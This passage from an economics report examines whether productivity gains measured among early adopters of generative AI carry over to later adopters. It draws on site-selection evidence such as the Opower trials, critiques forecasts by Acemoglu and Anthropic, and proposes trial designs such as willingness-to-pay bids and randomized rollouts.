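| Agarwal and colleagues | Open-source projects that adopted coding agents | Cannot tell | Compares a first AI tool with a second one |

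## Whether the firms studied stand for the rest of the economy

The company trials compared workers inside businesses that had already decided to try AI. The 66 firms in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, for example, wanted to be early adopters. A lottery inside such a firm makes the workers with and without the tool comparable, but the comparison doesn't measure how much other firms would gain. If early-adopting firms get more out of AI than others do, even a perfect trial will overstate the gains the others can expect. Economists call this site selection bias.

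Measuring this bias requires good trials of the same treatment at many sites, including late adopters. No such set of trials exists yet for AI, so the best evidence comes from trials of letters about electricity use.

### Home energy reports at 111 sites

Opower, an American company, mails reports to households on behalf of their electricity utilities. Each report compares the household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggests ways to save. Utilities can easily leave random households off the mailing list, so nearly every utility ran the program as a randomized trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected results from 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

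The program should have been easy to forecast. The letter was much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year, so opt-outs hardly affected the results. Allcott also had detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites, including their income, heating, house size and past electricity use. He used two standard methods to forecast the average result at the next 101 sites. One gave more weight to early households that resembled those at later sites. The other estimated how much each characteristic changed the saving, then adjusted the early average for differences between the early and later sites.

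| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| Average at the first ten sites | 1.67% |
| Forecast for later sites, reweighting households | 1.67% |
| Forecast for later sites, adjusting for each characteristic | 1.92% |
| Actual average at the next 101 sites | 1.26% |

The early average was about a third too high. Reweighting did not improve the forecast, and the other adjustment made it worse. In a national program, these forecasts would have overstated first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million. The effects also kept declining, averaging only 1.05% at the 46 sites that started after January 2012. Before Opower's first programs, academics had tested the idea on about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those at the first ten sites.

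### Why household data did not remove the error

The second adjustment went wrong because the household data did not capture every difference between the early and later sites. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and 36% of households at the later sites had it, compared with 12% at the early ones, so Allcott's calculation added about 0.24 points to the forecast. But the differences missing from the data lowered savings by much more.

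Some of the decline arose because utilities often chose to start with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and moved on to other customers if the program worked. Each new site within a utility saved about 0.09 points less than the one before. A bank would see the same pattern if it first gave an AI assistant to the department with the most paperwork.

The differences between utilities were mostly accidental. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to win their first ten customers, and nobody knew where the letters would work best. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more willing to sign up, and their customers also responded more to the letters. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later, after the early results came in and conservation rules tightened. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted the utility less.

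Average gains can shrink as AI spreads even if no firm can foresee its own gains. This can happen when the same trait makes a firm keen to adopt AI and makes AI work better there. For example, a firm with curious managers might adopt AI early because they like new things, and gain more because they are good at finding uses for it. Site selection therefore remains a concern even though the evidence that people can predict their own gains from AI is weak.

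Allcott could not estimate the effect of a utility's ownership from data on individuals, because every household at a site has the same utility. The 508,000 households therefore provided only ten observations of ownership. Data about the utilities explained more of the decline from earlier to later sites, but still slightly less than a third.

The same thing could happen in a study of AI. Suppose an insurer with well-organized records runs a trial in which novices gain 20% and experienced workers gain 10%. Half its staff are novices, so the average gain is 15%. At other insurers 80% of staff are novices, and a researcher who adjusts for this will forecast a gain of 18%. But those insurers have poorly organized records, so their novices gain only 8% and their experienced workers 4%, for an average of 7.2%. The adjustment correctly accounts for the share of novices but moves the forecast further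 from the true figure. Recruiting more workers at the first insurer would make the forecast more precise without correcting this error.

Early sites don't always have larger gains than the rest. Allcott compared all 111 sites with the country as a whole and found that the utilities using Opower's program still served richer and more environmentalist areas than the average utility did, which suggested smaller savings elsewhere. But by then these utilities were also more likely to be investor-owned, which suggested larger savings elsewhere. The first difference mattered more, and adjusting for both lowered the forecast of national savings from $1.80 billion to $1.45 billion a year.

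Allcott also describes a medical example in which the organization's skill mattered. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation that clears a hardened artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and low death rates could take part. The trials found that the operation worked fairly well, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. An AI system that needs careful setup may likewise do better at the companies that volunteer to test it.

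### The first public companies on ChatGPT Enterprise

Early corporate users of AI differ from other firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organizations. It compares a sample of US public companies that had bought the product by March 2026 with public companies that had not. The researchers had access to customer records because they work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors.

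| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |

The typical adopter had about 7 times as many employees as the typical non-adopter, but 11 times the revenue and 16 times the market value. Adopters tended to have more revenue per employee, even compared with firms of similar size in the same industry.

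Chatterji and colleagues then estimated the intangible assets, such as software, research and ways of organizing work, that each company had built up by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They based the estimates on the company's past spending on research and on administration and sales, and on the value of its software. Companies with more of each per employee were more likely to adopt. Outside technology and other research-heavy industries, the links with administrative and sales spending and with software were weaker and not statistically significant.

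These differences would produce site selection bias if intangible assets also raise the gain from AI. They may well do so, because a company with clean data and experienced technical staff can connect an AI system to its work more easily. McElheran and colleagues found that marginal adopters in manufacturing were much less likely to be highly digitized, which fits this argument. But Chatterji and colleagues did not measure gains, and large firms used the product less per employee than smaller adopters did. A company that already has excellent software might also have fewer problems left for AI to solve.

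The comparison probably understates some differences, because some of the "non-adopters" may use a rival product or let employees use personal accounts. It probably also misses others, because even the smaller public companies are large by the standards of the whole economy. We can't tell from these data how a family-owned builder, for example, differs from a listed company.

### Seven uses of AI at one retailer

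Researchers and firms also choose which uses of AI to study. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, show how much this choice can matter. They worked with a large cross-border online retail platform that added generative AI to seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. The same technical team built all seven, and the platform tested each in a randomized experiment. One of the researchers works for the platform, and two were its consultants.

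The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the uses. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%. Better interpretation of search queries and AI-written product descriptions typically raised sales by 2 to 3%, while an experiment in advertising found no detectable effect. The researchers had different measures for the other two uses. AI helped the platform win 15% more of its disputes over refunded card payments, and live translation of chats raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

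Even with flawless experiments, readers might have concluded that generative AI raises a retailer's sales by 16% if the platform had allowed a study of only the chatbot, or that it has no effect if the study had covered only the advertising tool. Firms are more likely to invite researchers to study a success. The platform also went on to use AI in more than 60 applications by 2025, so the original seven may not be typical even of this company.

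The size of the effect depended largely on what AI replaced. Shoppers in the chatbot experiment's control group got no help before buying, whereas the control group in the search experiment already had a good search engine. A retailer with a large support team would probably gain less than 16.3% from the same chatbot. Later adopters could gain more if they are small firms that have never been able to afford to offer shoppers help, or less if they lack the product data that a chatbot needs to give useful answers. Some of the extra sales may have come from competitors, so the effect on total retail output could be smaller.

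### What executives report

Surveys of executives cover many more ordinary firms than trials do. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives in four countries, about 70% of firms used AI. More than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the revised paper, the figure for labor productivity alone is 89%, according to People Matters, a human-resources news site.

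If 89% of firms saw no effect on productivity, at most 11% saw one, so even if all of those used AI, only about one AI-using firm in six noticed a change. In trials, by contrast, workers gained 15% or 26%. Site selection is one possible explanation for the difference.

However, a large gain for a few workers can be hard to notice in a whole company's productivity. If an assistant makes customer-support agents 15% more productive, and they are 5% of the workforce, output per worker rises by about 0.75%. Few executives could distinguish that from an ordinary good year. Many firms also used AI lightly. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. They expected a larger effect in future, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

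For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives, who said that AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025. The researchers calculated a substantially smaller gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI. They suggest that revenue takes time to catch up with better work. Executives may also overrate a tool they chose to buy, as the developers in METR's study overestimated the time that AI saved them.

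The calculated productivity gain was about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. High-skill industries had also invested the most in AI, so adoption was further along where gains were larger. If high-skill firms made up three-quarters of AI users but only a third of the economy, users would gain 0.7% on average, while the whole economy would gain 0.53% if every firm adopted AI and each sector's gain stayed the same. But part of the difference between sectors may reflect how much firms had invested, and could shrink as sectors that invested less catch up.

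More than 40% of the companies had not invested in AI by the end of 2025. Of those, 42% said the technology was too immature, and 36% said their workers were not trained to use it. The first answer suggests that a firm expects little gain, as in a Roy model with equal costs. The second suggests a barrier that could be holding back firms with a lot to gain.

### Acemoglu's forecast, term by term

Forecasts for the whole economy have to assume something about how these firms compare with the rest. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) makes a well-known, cautious forecast for the United States. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the economy is approximately those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

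Acemoglu starts with tasks that AI could perform or speed up considerably, which account for 19.9% of the economy. He then assumes businesses will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of this work within ten years, a figure from research on the cost of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. For these tasks, he assumes AI cuts labor costs by 27%. Labor is a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving on them is about 14.4%.

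0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

AI would therefore raise total factor productivity, the amount produced from given quantities of labor and capital, by about 0.66% over the whole decade.

The 27% in Acemoglu's forecast is the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang and a 14% gain in an early version of the call-center study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The call center belonged to an early adopter, a company that had chosen to install AI, and both studies used tools from the first years of generative AI. Acemoglu's forecast would have been 0.34% if he had used only the call-center study and 0.98% if he had used only the writing experiment.

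We can test how much the forecast depends on later adopters by changing the saving assumed for their share of the affected work. The table shows the ten-year gain if later adopters save half as much as the early studies found, or one and a half times as much.

| Share of affected work done by later adopters | Half the early saving | Same saving | One and a half times the early saving |
|---|---|---|---|
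| 50% | 0.50% | 0.66% | 0.83% |
| 80% | 0.40% | 0.66% | 0.92% |
| 100% | 0.33% | 0.66% | 0.99% |

If later adopters do 80% of the affected work, the forecast could rise or fall by about 0.26 percentage points, or 40% of the original figure. Even in the most favorable case, the total stays below 1%.

The true range is probably wider, because businesses are less likely to use AI for work where it saves little. Suppose that halving the saving on all affected work also reduced the share worth automating from 23% to 15%. The gain would then be 0.22%. If the saving were one and a half times as large and the share rose to 35%, the gain would be 1.5%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about seven, compared with three when only the saving changes.

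Acemoglu argues that his forecast of 0.66% may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no clear measure of success, so he expects smaller savings. Allowing for this lowers his forecast to 0.53%, equivalent to halving the saving on about 40% of the affected work. This is sorting on gains among tasks instead of people or firms, so it could happen even if every firm adopted AI on the same day. The argument is weaker now because AI can do much harder work than the models in those early studies could, but the gains on hard tasks in ordinary firms remain poorly measured.

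Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with different inputs. It takes its cost savings from studies of businesses that had adopted generative AI, so it is also unclear whether those savings would apply to businesses that had not. Baslandze and colleagues cite a forecast by Aghion and Bunel, who used a similar framework and estimated a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

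### A forecast from Claude's users

Anthropic estimates from conversations with Claude that annual labor productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points, which corresponds to about 1.1 points a year in total factor productivity. Over a decade that comes to roughly 11%, some 16 times Acemoglu's figure, although both calculations rely on Hulten's theorem.

Most of the gap between Anthropic's estimate and Acemoglu's forecast comes from the time saved per task. Anthropic measures the gain on a task as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the time it takes without AI to the time it takes with AI. An 80% saving makes a task five times as fast, so the gain is the logarithm of 5, or 1.61. At that rate, adding 18 points to labor productivity over ten years would require AI to speed up about 11% of all paid work, compared with 4.6% in Acemoglu's forecast. The share of work differs by a factor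 of about 2.4, while the gain per task, after allowing for labor's share of costs, differs by a factor of between six and seven. Newer models explain some of the difference in gain per task. Anthropic also acknowledges that its estimate omits the time people spend checking and improving Claude's work after the conversation ends, and that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings.

Anthropic says its calculation treats Claude's time estimates as reliable averages across all instances of each task, and assumes that the whole economy will adopt Claude or similar systems. It doesn't test whether non-users would save as much time as users, and users themselves might save less on the tasks they now do without Claude. Anthropic hints at this second limit when it notes that its reported 87% time saving on documents such as invoices and memos applies to the types of document Claude is asked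 to handle.

The forecast depends heavily on how much time AI saves. If AI saved 40% of the time instead of 80%, workers would do a task only 1.67 times as fast instead of five times, and the gain per task would fall from 1.61 to 0.51 in log terms. If this were true of all the work in the forecast, the annual increase would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.6. If it were true of half the work, the increase would be 1.2 points. A saving of 90% across all the work would raise the increase to about 2.6 points.

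Anthropic makes the estimate more cautious by assuming no gain on tasks that did not appear in its sample, though later users may use AI for some of them. In a later report, Anthropic found that people use Claude for a wider variety of purposes in places with higher adoption and income. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the next users will simply do more of the same tasks.

Anthropic later roughly halved its forecast to account for failed tasks, but that correction is still based on current users. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, businesses that connected Claude to their own software succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Success rates could be higher or lower among people who have not yet started using AI.

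Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, argues that forecasts of large gains from AI implicitly assume that firms that are less exposed or adopt later will gain as much as the most exposed early adopters. He proposes to test this with Canadian business records, grouping firms according to the share of their pre-ChatGPT payroll that went to jobs AI could assist. For each pair of neighboring groups, he would divide the difference in productivity growth by the difference in AI use, which gives the average gain of the extra adopters in the more exposed group. This assumes that exposure affects productivity only through AI use, which is doubtful if, for example, office-based firms recovered differently from the pandemic. Agyekum has so far tried the wider method only on 20,000 simulated firms, where it detected the diminishing returns he had built into the data.

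## Trials that would measure the gains of later adopters

Forecasters have to estimate later adopters' gains from the savings of current users, because researchers have measured hardly anyone else's. A trial that measures later adopters' gains has to get some reluctant people to use AI, leave equally reluctant people without it, and record how reluctant each person was. A lottery for licenses can't do this alone, because reluctant winners don't use their licenses.

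### Naming a price before the draw

Before drawing lots, researchers can ask people what the tool is worth to them. People have no money at stake when they answer an ordinary survey question and may answer carelessly, so economists often use a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Each person states the most she would pay, and the seller then draws a price at random. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid, and otherwise she can't buy.

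Suppose an AI subscription is worth $30 a month to a freelancer. Her bid determines whether she buys it but not what she pays, so she does best by bidding exactly $30. If she bids $40 and the price comes out at $35, she pays $5 more than the subscription is worth to her. If she bids $20 and the price comes out at $25, she misses the chance to buy it for $5 less than it is worth to her.

The random price draw also works as a lottery among people who made the same bid. Of two freelancers who both bid $30, one may draw $10 and get the subscription while the other draws $45 and goes without. Across many such people, the difference in average output between those who got the tool and those who didn't estimates the mean gain for people who value it at $30. Repeating the comparison at other bids shows how the gain changes with willingness to pay, which traces the marginal treatment effect. The bids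 measure reluctance directly, so the researcher doesn't have to infer it from take-up.

### Water filters in Ghana

Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and utilizing willingness to pay*, used this method to sell household water filters in northern Ghana. Their 2018 working paper describes the sale to 1,265 women in 15 villages. About half of them made bids, and the rest could buy a filter at a fixed price of 2, 4 or 6 cedis. A filter cost about 21 cedis ($15) to make and deliver, but the median bid was 2.5 cedis, so hardly any of these households would have bought one at full price.

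The women first practiced on a bar of soap. Before each draw, the surveyor asked whether the woman would still want the item at slightly more than her bid, and let her raise the bid until she no longer wanted to. The bids seem to have been serious, since 269 of the 272 women who drew a price they had said they would pay did pay it.

After one month, the filters had cut the share of young children with recent diarrhea by about 7 percentage points, from 21%, and the benefit hardly varied with how much a household had bid. A year later, the estimated benefit was 45 percentage points greater for households that had bid 4 cedis than for those that had bid 2, with a standard error of 14. That gap is very large compared with the starting rate of 21%, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. In households with below-median bids, children seemed to be worse off with a filter than without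 one.

Use had also diverged after a year, when 59% of buyers who had bid 4 cedis had filtered water ready to drink, compared with 35% of those who had bid 2. Berry and colleagues suspect that some families stopped taking other precautions, such as boiling water or fetching it from a cleaner source, and did not resume them when they stopped using the filter. People who bid more did gain more, but a researcher who stopped after a month would have concluded that they didn't. Researchers running an AI trial could make the same mistake if reluctant users take months to stop using the tool.

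The method needs a large sample. Too few women made the same bid for Berry and colleagues to compare winners with losers at each bid, so they pooled women with similar bids. They reported estimates only for bids from 1 to 6 cedis, which leaves out roughly the tenth of women most willing to pay and the tenth least willing. Bids also understated demand. At 2 cedis, the share willing to buy was 18 percentage points lower among bidders than among women who were offered a fixed price. Averaged over the three prices, the gap was 20 points for the most risk-averse third and 5 for the least risk-averse, so a low bid can reflect dislike of the random draw as well as a low opinion of the filter.

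### Bids for AI

No AI trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how productivity gains varied with what people bid for access to AI. The nearest is an experiment that Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered as *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures, with AI recommendations for one set of 30 tasks and without them for another. Each person would then bid for AI recommendations on a final set, with the price drawn at random between 5 cents and $1.05. The researchers could then compare each bid with that person's measured gain from AI. They were due to finish in October 2026 and have posted no results.

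The experiment should show whether people recognize their gain after trying AI on a simple task, but non-users must decide whether to adopt it before they have much experience. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, an early study of Microsoft's tools, Edelman, Ngwe and Peng found that people who had tried a tool would pay more for it than people who had only heard about it. A researcher who wants to predict the order of adoption should therefore collect bids before anyone tries the tool. A second round of bids afterwards would show how much the ranking changes with experience.

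A trial that sets the price of an AI tool at random must also measure output without the tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bid for the chance to do a task with an AI tool and earn 50 cents if they succeeded. People whose bids were too low didn't do the task, so they provide no measure of output without AI.

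Bids can also depend on factors that have little to do with productivity. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, asked about 2,000 parents to bid for a premium AI subscription for their teenagers. The parents bid much more if they thought many other teenagers were using AI. At work, an employee may bid little because her employer would keep most of the value of her extra output. These influences don't invalidate the design, since reluctance is supposed to include every reason for holding back. But if employers decide who gets a subscription, the people who would bid low may not be the people who adopt late.

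Free chatbots make this design more expensive, because many of the remaining non-users have in effect already turned down a price of zero, so the range of prices has to extend below it. The researcher might draw a price of minus $50, for example, and pay a person that amount to work with the assistant for a week. Once nearly everyone uses AI, non-users are hard to find, and losing bidders open a free chatbot instead, so the draw measures what a paid tool adds to a free one.

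### Letting people change their odds

*Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) develops a theory of experiments in which people's preferences influence their chance of treatment. It addresses cases where researchers cannot observe how much effort people put into using the treatment. A worker who expects nothing from an AI assistant, for example, may give it two halfhearted tries. A small gain could then mean that the tool doesn't suit her work or that she never learned to use it, and assigning the tool by an ordinary lottery doesn't show which.

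A company could run a simple version without collecting bids. Every worker starts with a 50% chance of a license. She can pay $20 to raise it to 75%, or accept $20 to lower it to 25%. Her choice shows how much she wants the tool, but chance still determines whether she gets it, so at every level of willingness some workers get a license and others don't. Uneven odds make the estimates less precise. To match the precision of a group in which half the workers get a license, a group in which 25% or 75% do has to be a third larger.

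If reluctant winners gain less than keen ones, the company still needs to know whether they tried. It could pay a random selection of winners at each level to practice for an hour a week. If practice closes the gap, low effort was the problem, and later adopters could gain as much with support. If the gap remains, the tool probably suits the reluctant winners less.

### Offers of different strength

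The trial described earlier, which requires no bids or payments, gives one group no offer, another a plain offer and a third an offer with training. It measures the mean gain of the people who adopt at each stronger offer but would not have adopted at the weaker one. The main obstacle is that it requires many workers.

Suppose output varies between workers with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a true effect with the usual 5% test. The plain offer, which 30% of workers accept, raises the group's output by 5.1%. To detect that, the company needs

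people per group = 2 × 7.85 × 30² ÷ 5.1² ≈ 540

The 7.85 comes from the chosen test and the 80% chance, and the 2 is there because luck affects both groups.

Now suppose the company wants to show that the first users gain more (17%) than the newcomers whom training brings in (9%). It has to divide the effect of the plain offer by 0.3, divide the additional effect of training by 0.5, and subtract one from the other. In terms of the three groups' average output, that is

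difference in gains = 5.33 × plain offer − 3.33 × no offer − 2 × training

The same multipliers apply to the random error in each group's average. If chance raises the plain-offer group's output by 1 point, the estimated gain is 3.3 points too high for the first users and 2 points too low for the newcomers, so the difference between them is off by 5.3 points. To combine the errors of the three groups, the company squares the multipliers and adds the squares, which gives 43.6, compared with 2 for the simple comparison.

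people per group = 43.6 × 7.85 × 30² ÷ 8² ≈ 4,800

The noise term is almost 22 times as large. The difference to be detected is also larger, at 8 points instead of 5.1, which partly offsets the noise, but each group still needs about nine times as many people. With only 540 people per group, the company would have about a 16% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably report that early and later users gained about the same, even though one group gained nearly twice as much.

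The 4,800 also assumes strong sorting and a very persuasive training course. The table relaxes each assumption in turn.

| What the trial has to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Effect of a plain offer (5.1) | 540 |
| First users gain 17, newcomers 9; training raises take-up from 30% to 80% | 4,800 |
| First users gain 17, newcomers 12; training raises take-up only to 50% | 30,000 |
| First users gain 12.1, newcomers 9.8; training raises take-up to 80% | 58,000 |

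The trial in the last row uses the earlier example, in which gains correlated at only 0.3 with willingness to adopt. Few employers could run it.

Such trials may be missing because an employer would have to run them while much of the benefit went to forecasters and other firms. An employer mostly wants to know whether the tool is worth buying, and a trial of 1,080 workers in two groups is enough to find out. Comparing early and later users takes 14,400 workers in three groups. The six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the largest so far, had 7,137 workers in two groups. The employer must also train 4,800 of the 14,400, which takes 9,600 working days if the course lasts two days.

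Companies can run the trial with fewer workers in two ways. If workers' output before the trial has a correlation of 0.7 with their output during it, adjusting for past output roughly halves the number of workers needed. Assigning half of the workers to the plain-offer group, whose average has the largest multiplier, lowers the total from 14,400 to about 12,600.

Knowing in advance who is keen would help much more. Suppose the company could identify the 30% who would accept a plain offer and the 50% who would need training, and then gave AI to a random half of each group. If all the chosen workers used it and nobody else did, about 2,400 people in total would be enough, because the company would no longer have to divide small effects by take-up. No real company could sort its workers so cleanly, but bids provide some of the same information. In Ghana, Berry and colleagues got confidence intervals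 that were 40% narrower on average when they used the bids than when they inferred willingness from purchases.

A trial registered in May 2026 varies the price of AI instead of the training. In *Economic Incentives, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Productivity*, Chen, Han and Yi (2026) plan to assign about 1,200 laboratory participants to no AI, AI they must pay for, free AI or subsidized AI. They calculate that the trial can detect a difference of 0.17 standard deviations in output between people with paid and free AI. If free access raised take-up by 30 percentage points, the additional users would have to gain about 0.57 standard deviations (0.17 ÷ 0.3) for the trial to detect their gain reliably. Showing that they gained less than the paying users would be even harder. The researchers also plan to test whether the effect of AI prices depends on how participants are paid, but the smallest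 effect they can detect in that comparison is 0.42 standard deviations.

Graded offers stop working once almost everyone accepts the weakest one. If a plain offer brings take-up to 90% and training raises it to 95%, even a 9% gain among the extra adopters raises the group's output by only 0.45%. The company would need about 70,000 people per group to detect that difference.

### Drawing lots for who goes first

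Companies often give a new tool to one department at a time. If a company chooses the order at random, the departments still waiting serve as a control group, and every department eventually gets the tool. To learn about later adopters, the company also has to record, before announcing the order, who wants the tool.

Suppose an insurer has 40 claims teams. It asks each team how soon it would like the AI assistant, and classifies 20 as keen and 20 as reluctant. It then randomly picks 10 teams from each group to start in January, and the other 20 start in July. In June, it compares the January and July teams within each group to estimate the effect separately for keen and reluctant teams. Asking teams is easy, but some may claim to be keen to please a manager. The insurer would get more honest answers if it offered teams a slightly better chance of an early start in exchange for some of their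 training budget, as in a selective trial.

Because whole teams get the tool together, their results include review bottlenecks and other crowding within the team, which a trial that assigns the tool to individual workers would partly miss. But teammates tend to have good and bad months together, so a team of ten provides less information than ten workers from different teams. If the correlation between teammates' output is 0.1, a trial with teams of ten needs 1.9 times as many workers as one that assigns the tool individually. Forty teams would be far too few to show that keen teams gain more, unless the difference were very large.

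The insurer would also learn little if reluctant teams got the assistant and ignored it. The lottery would measure the effect of giving them access, but not what they would gain from using it, so the insurer might need to add training or protected time.

Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, are studying a rollout that came close to this design. In 2024 and 2025, a large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support workers a set of AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and makes suggestions. It extended the tools to everyone after several quarters. The trial covers thousands of workers, and those who served the same customer either all had the tools or all lacked them. Bloom and Moore will examine take-up and differences by skill and length of service, but their registration does not mention recording who wanted the tools beforehand.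 Asking workers this before the rollout could have made the trial a large test of whether reluctant workers gain less.

Once every team has access, a company can randomize only the order in which teams get a better model, which measures the gain from upgrading rather than from adopting AI.

### Paying keen users to stop

When nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can still take it away from some people temporarily. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT users in the United States in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Of the 7,900 people they screened, 2,895 were willing to go without AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 625 people to give it up for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 addresses of AI services.

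The study measured loneliness, which fell slightly, and time spent working, which did not change detectably. It did not measure output, and someone without AI could get less done in the same hours. But it shows that the design is workable. Among people in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% complied fully. Dropout was a larger problem, at 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group. This difference may be because the two-week group had $80 to lose by breaking the rules and the one-day group only $5.71. A productivity study would have to pay both groups enough to stay.

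The design measures what current users gain, but only those who accept the payment, and METR had trouble getting keen developers to do so. It now suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It also suggests assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would make it harder for developers to hold back the tasks that AI helps with most, but METR expects that even more people would refuse to take part and that the estimates would be less precise.

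Researchers could measure how reluctant users are to work without AI by asking each one the least she would accept to do so for a week, and then drawing a payment at random. If the payment is at least as high as her figure, she gives up AI for the week and gets the money. Otherwise she keeps using AI. This reverses the Ghanaian method and would show whether people who demand more money to give up AI also lose more output without it.

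This trial would need fewer people than one with graded offers, because the payment changes what nearly everyone in the group does. Assuming the same variation in output as before, a trial with about 50 people per group could detect a 17% gain. One with about 1,800 people in total could distinguish a 17% gain among early adopters from a 9% gain among recent ones. However, at METR's original rate of $150 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $6,000 a person, so paying the half who work without AI would cost about $5.3 million.

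A trial could compare recent adopters with early ones. Recent adopters are the closest available match for people who have not yet started, so this comparison becomes more useful as non-users become scarce. Zhao and colleagues expect such experiments to become increasingly necessary for the same reason. But early adopters have also had more practice, so the researcher would need to separate the effect of practice from lasting differences between the groups.

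The slowdown from losing a tool can also differ from the speedup from gaining it. A programmer who has worked with AI for three years may be slower without it than she was before she started, which would make her gain look too large. If she knows she gets AI back next Monday, she may put off the tasks it helps with most, which would make the gain look too small. Giving her a fixed set of tasks prevents the second problem but not the first. Once a company has rebuilt its work around AI, a week without it mainly measures the disruption caused by taking it away.

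### Testing for diminishing returns across firms

All these trials include only people and companies that agree to take part, so site selection bias can recur. Agyekum's proposed test would avoid this bias because the Canadian records cover businesses in general. The test has not yet produced a finding, but his simulations show where it is likely to work.

In the simulated data, an extra standard deviation of exposure (the share of payroll in jobs that AI could assist) raised productivity by 1.4% among firms below the median and by 0.4% among firms above it. Errors in measuring exposure and the closure of weaker firms both reduced the estimated drop, which was about 70% of the true one.

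The curve can flatten even if later adopters gain as much as earlier ones. Suppose take-up is 30%, 50% and 60% in three groups of firms with rising exposure, and every adopter gains 10%. Average productivity then rises by 3%, 5% and 6%, so the increase from one group to the next shrinks. Dividing each increase between groups by the matching difference in take-up, as Agyekum also does, gives the correct gain of 10%.

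This works only where take-up rises steeply. Take-up rose from 32% in the least exposed fifth of simulated firms to 49% in the next fifth, and the estimated gain of the extra adopters was 7.7%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Between the two most exposed fifths, take-up rose only from about 70% to 77%, and the estimate was −2.9%, with a standard error of 63.5 points. That is consistent with the extra adopters losing most of their output or more than tripling it. Agyekum recommends comparing thirds instead of fifths, which widens the differences in take-up but leaves fewer points on the curve.

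Real Canadian firms may be harder to study than the simulated ones. In the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses used AI, well below the rate in even the least exposed simulated group. If take-up differs by only a few percentage points between groups of real firms, the estimates could be imprecise along the whole curve.
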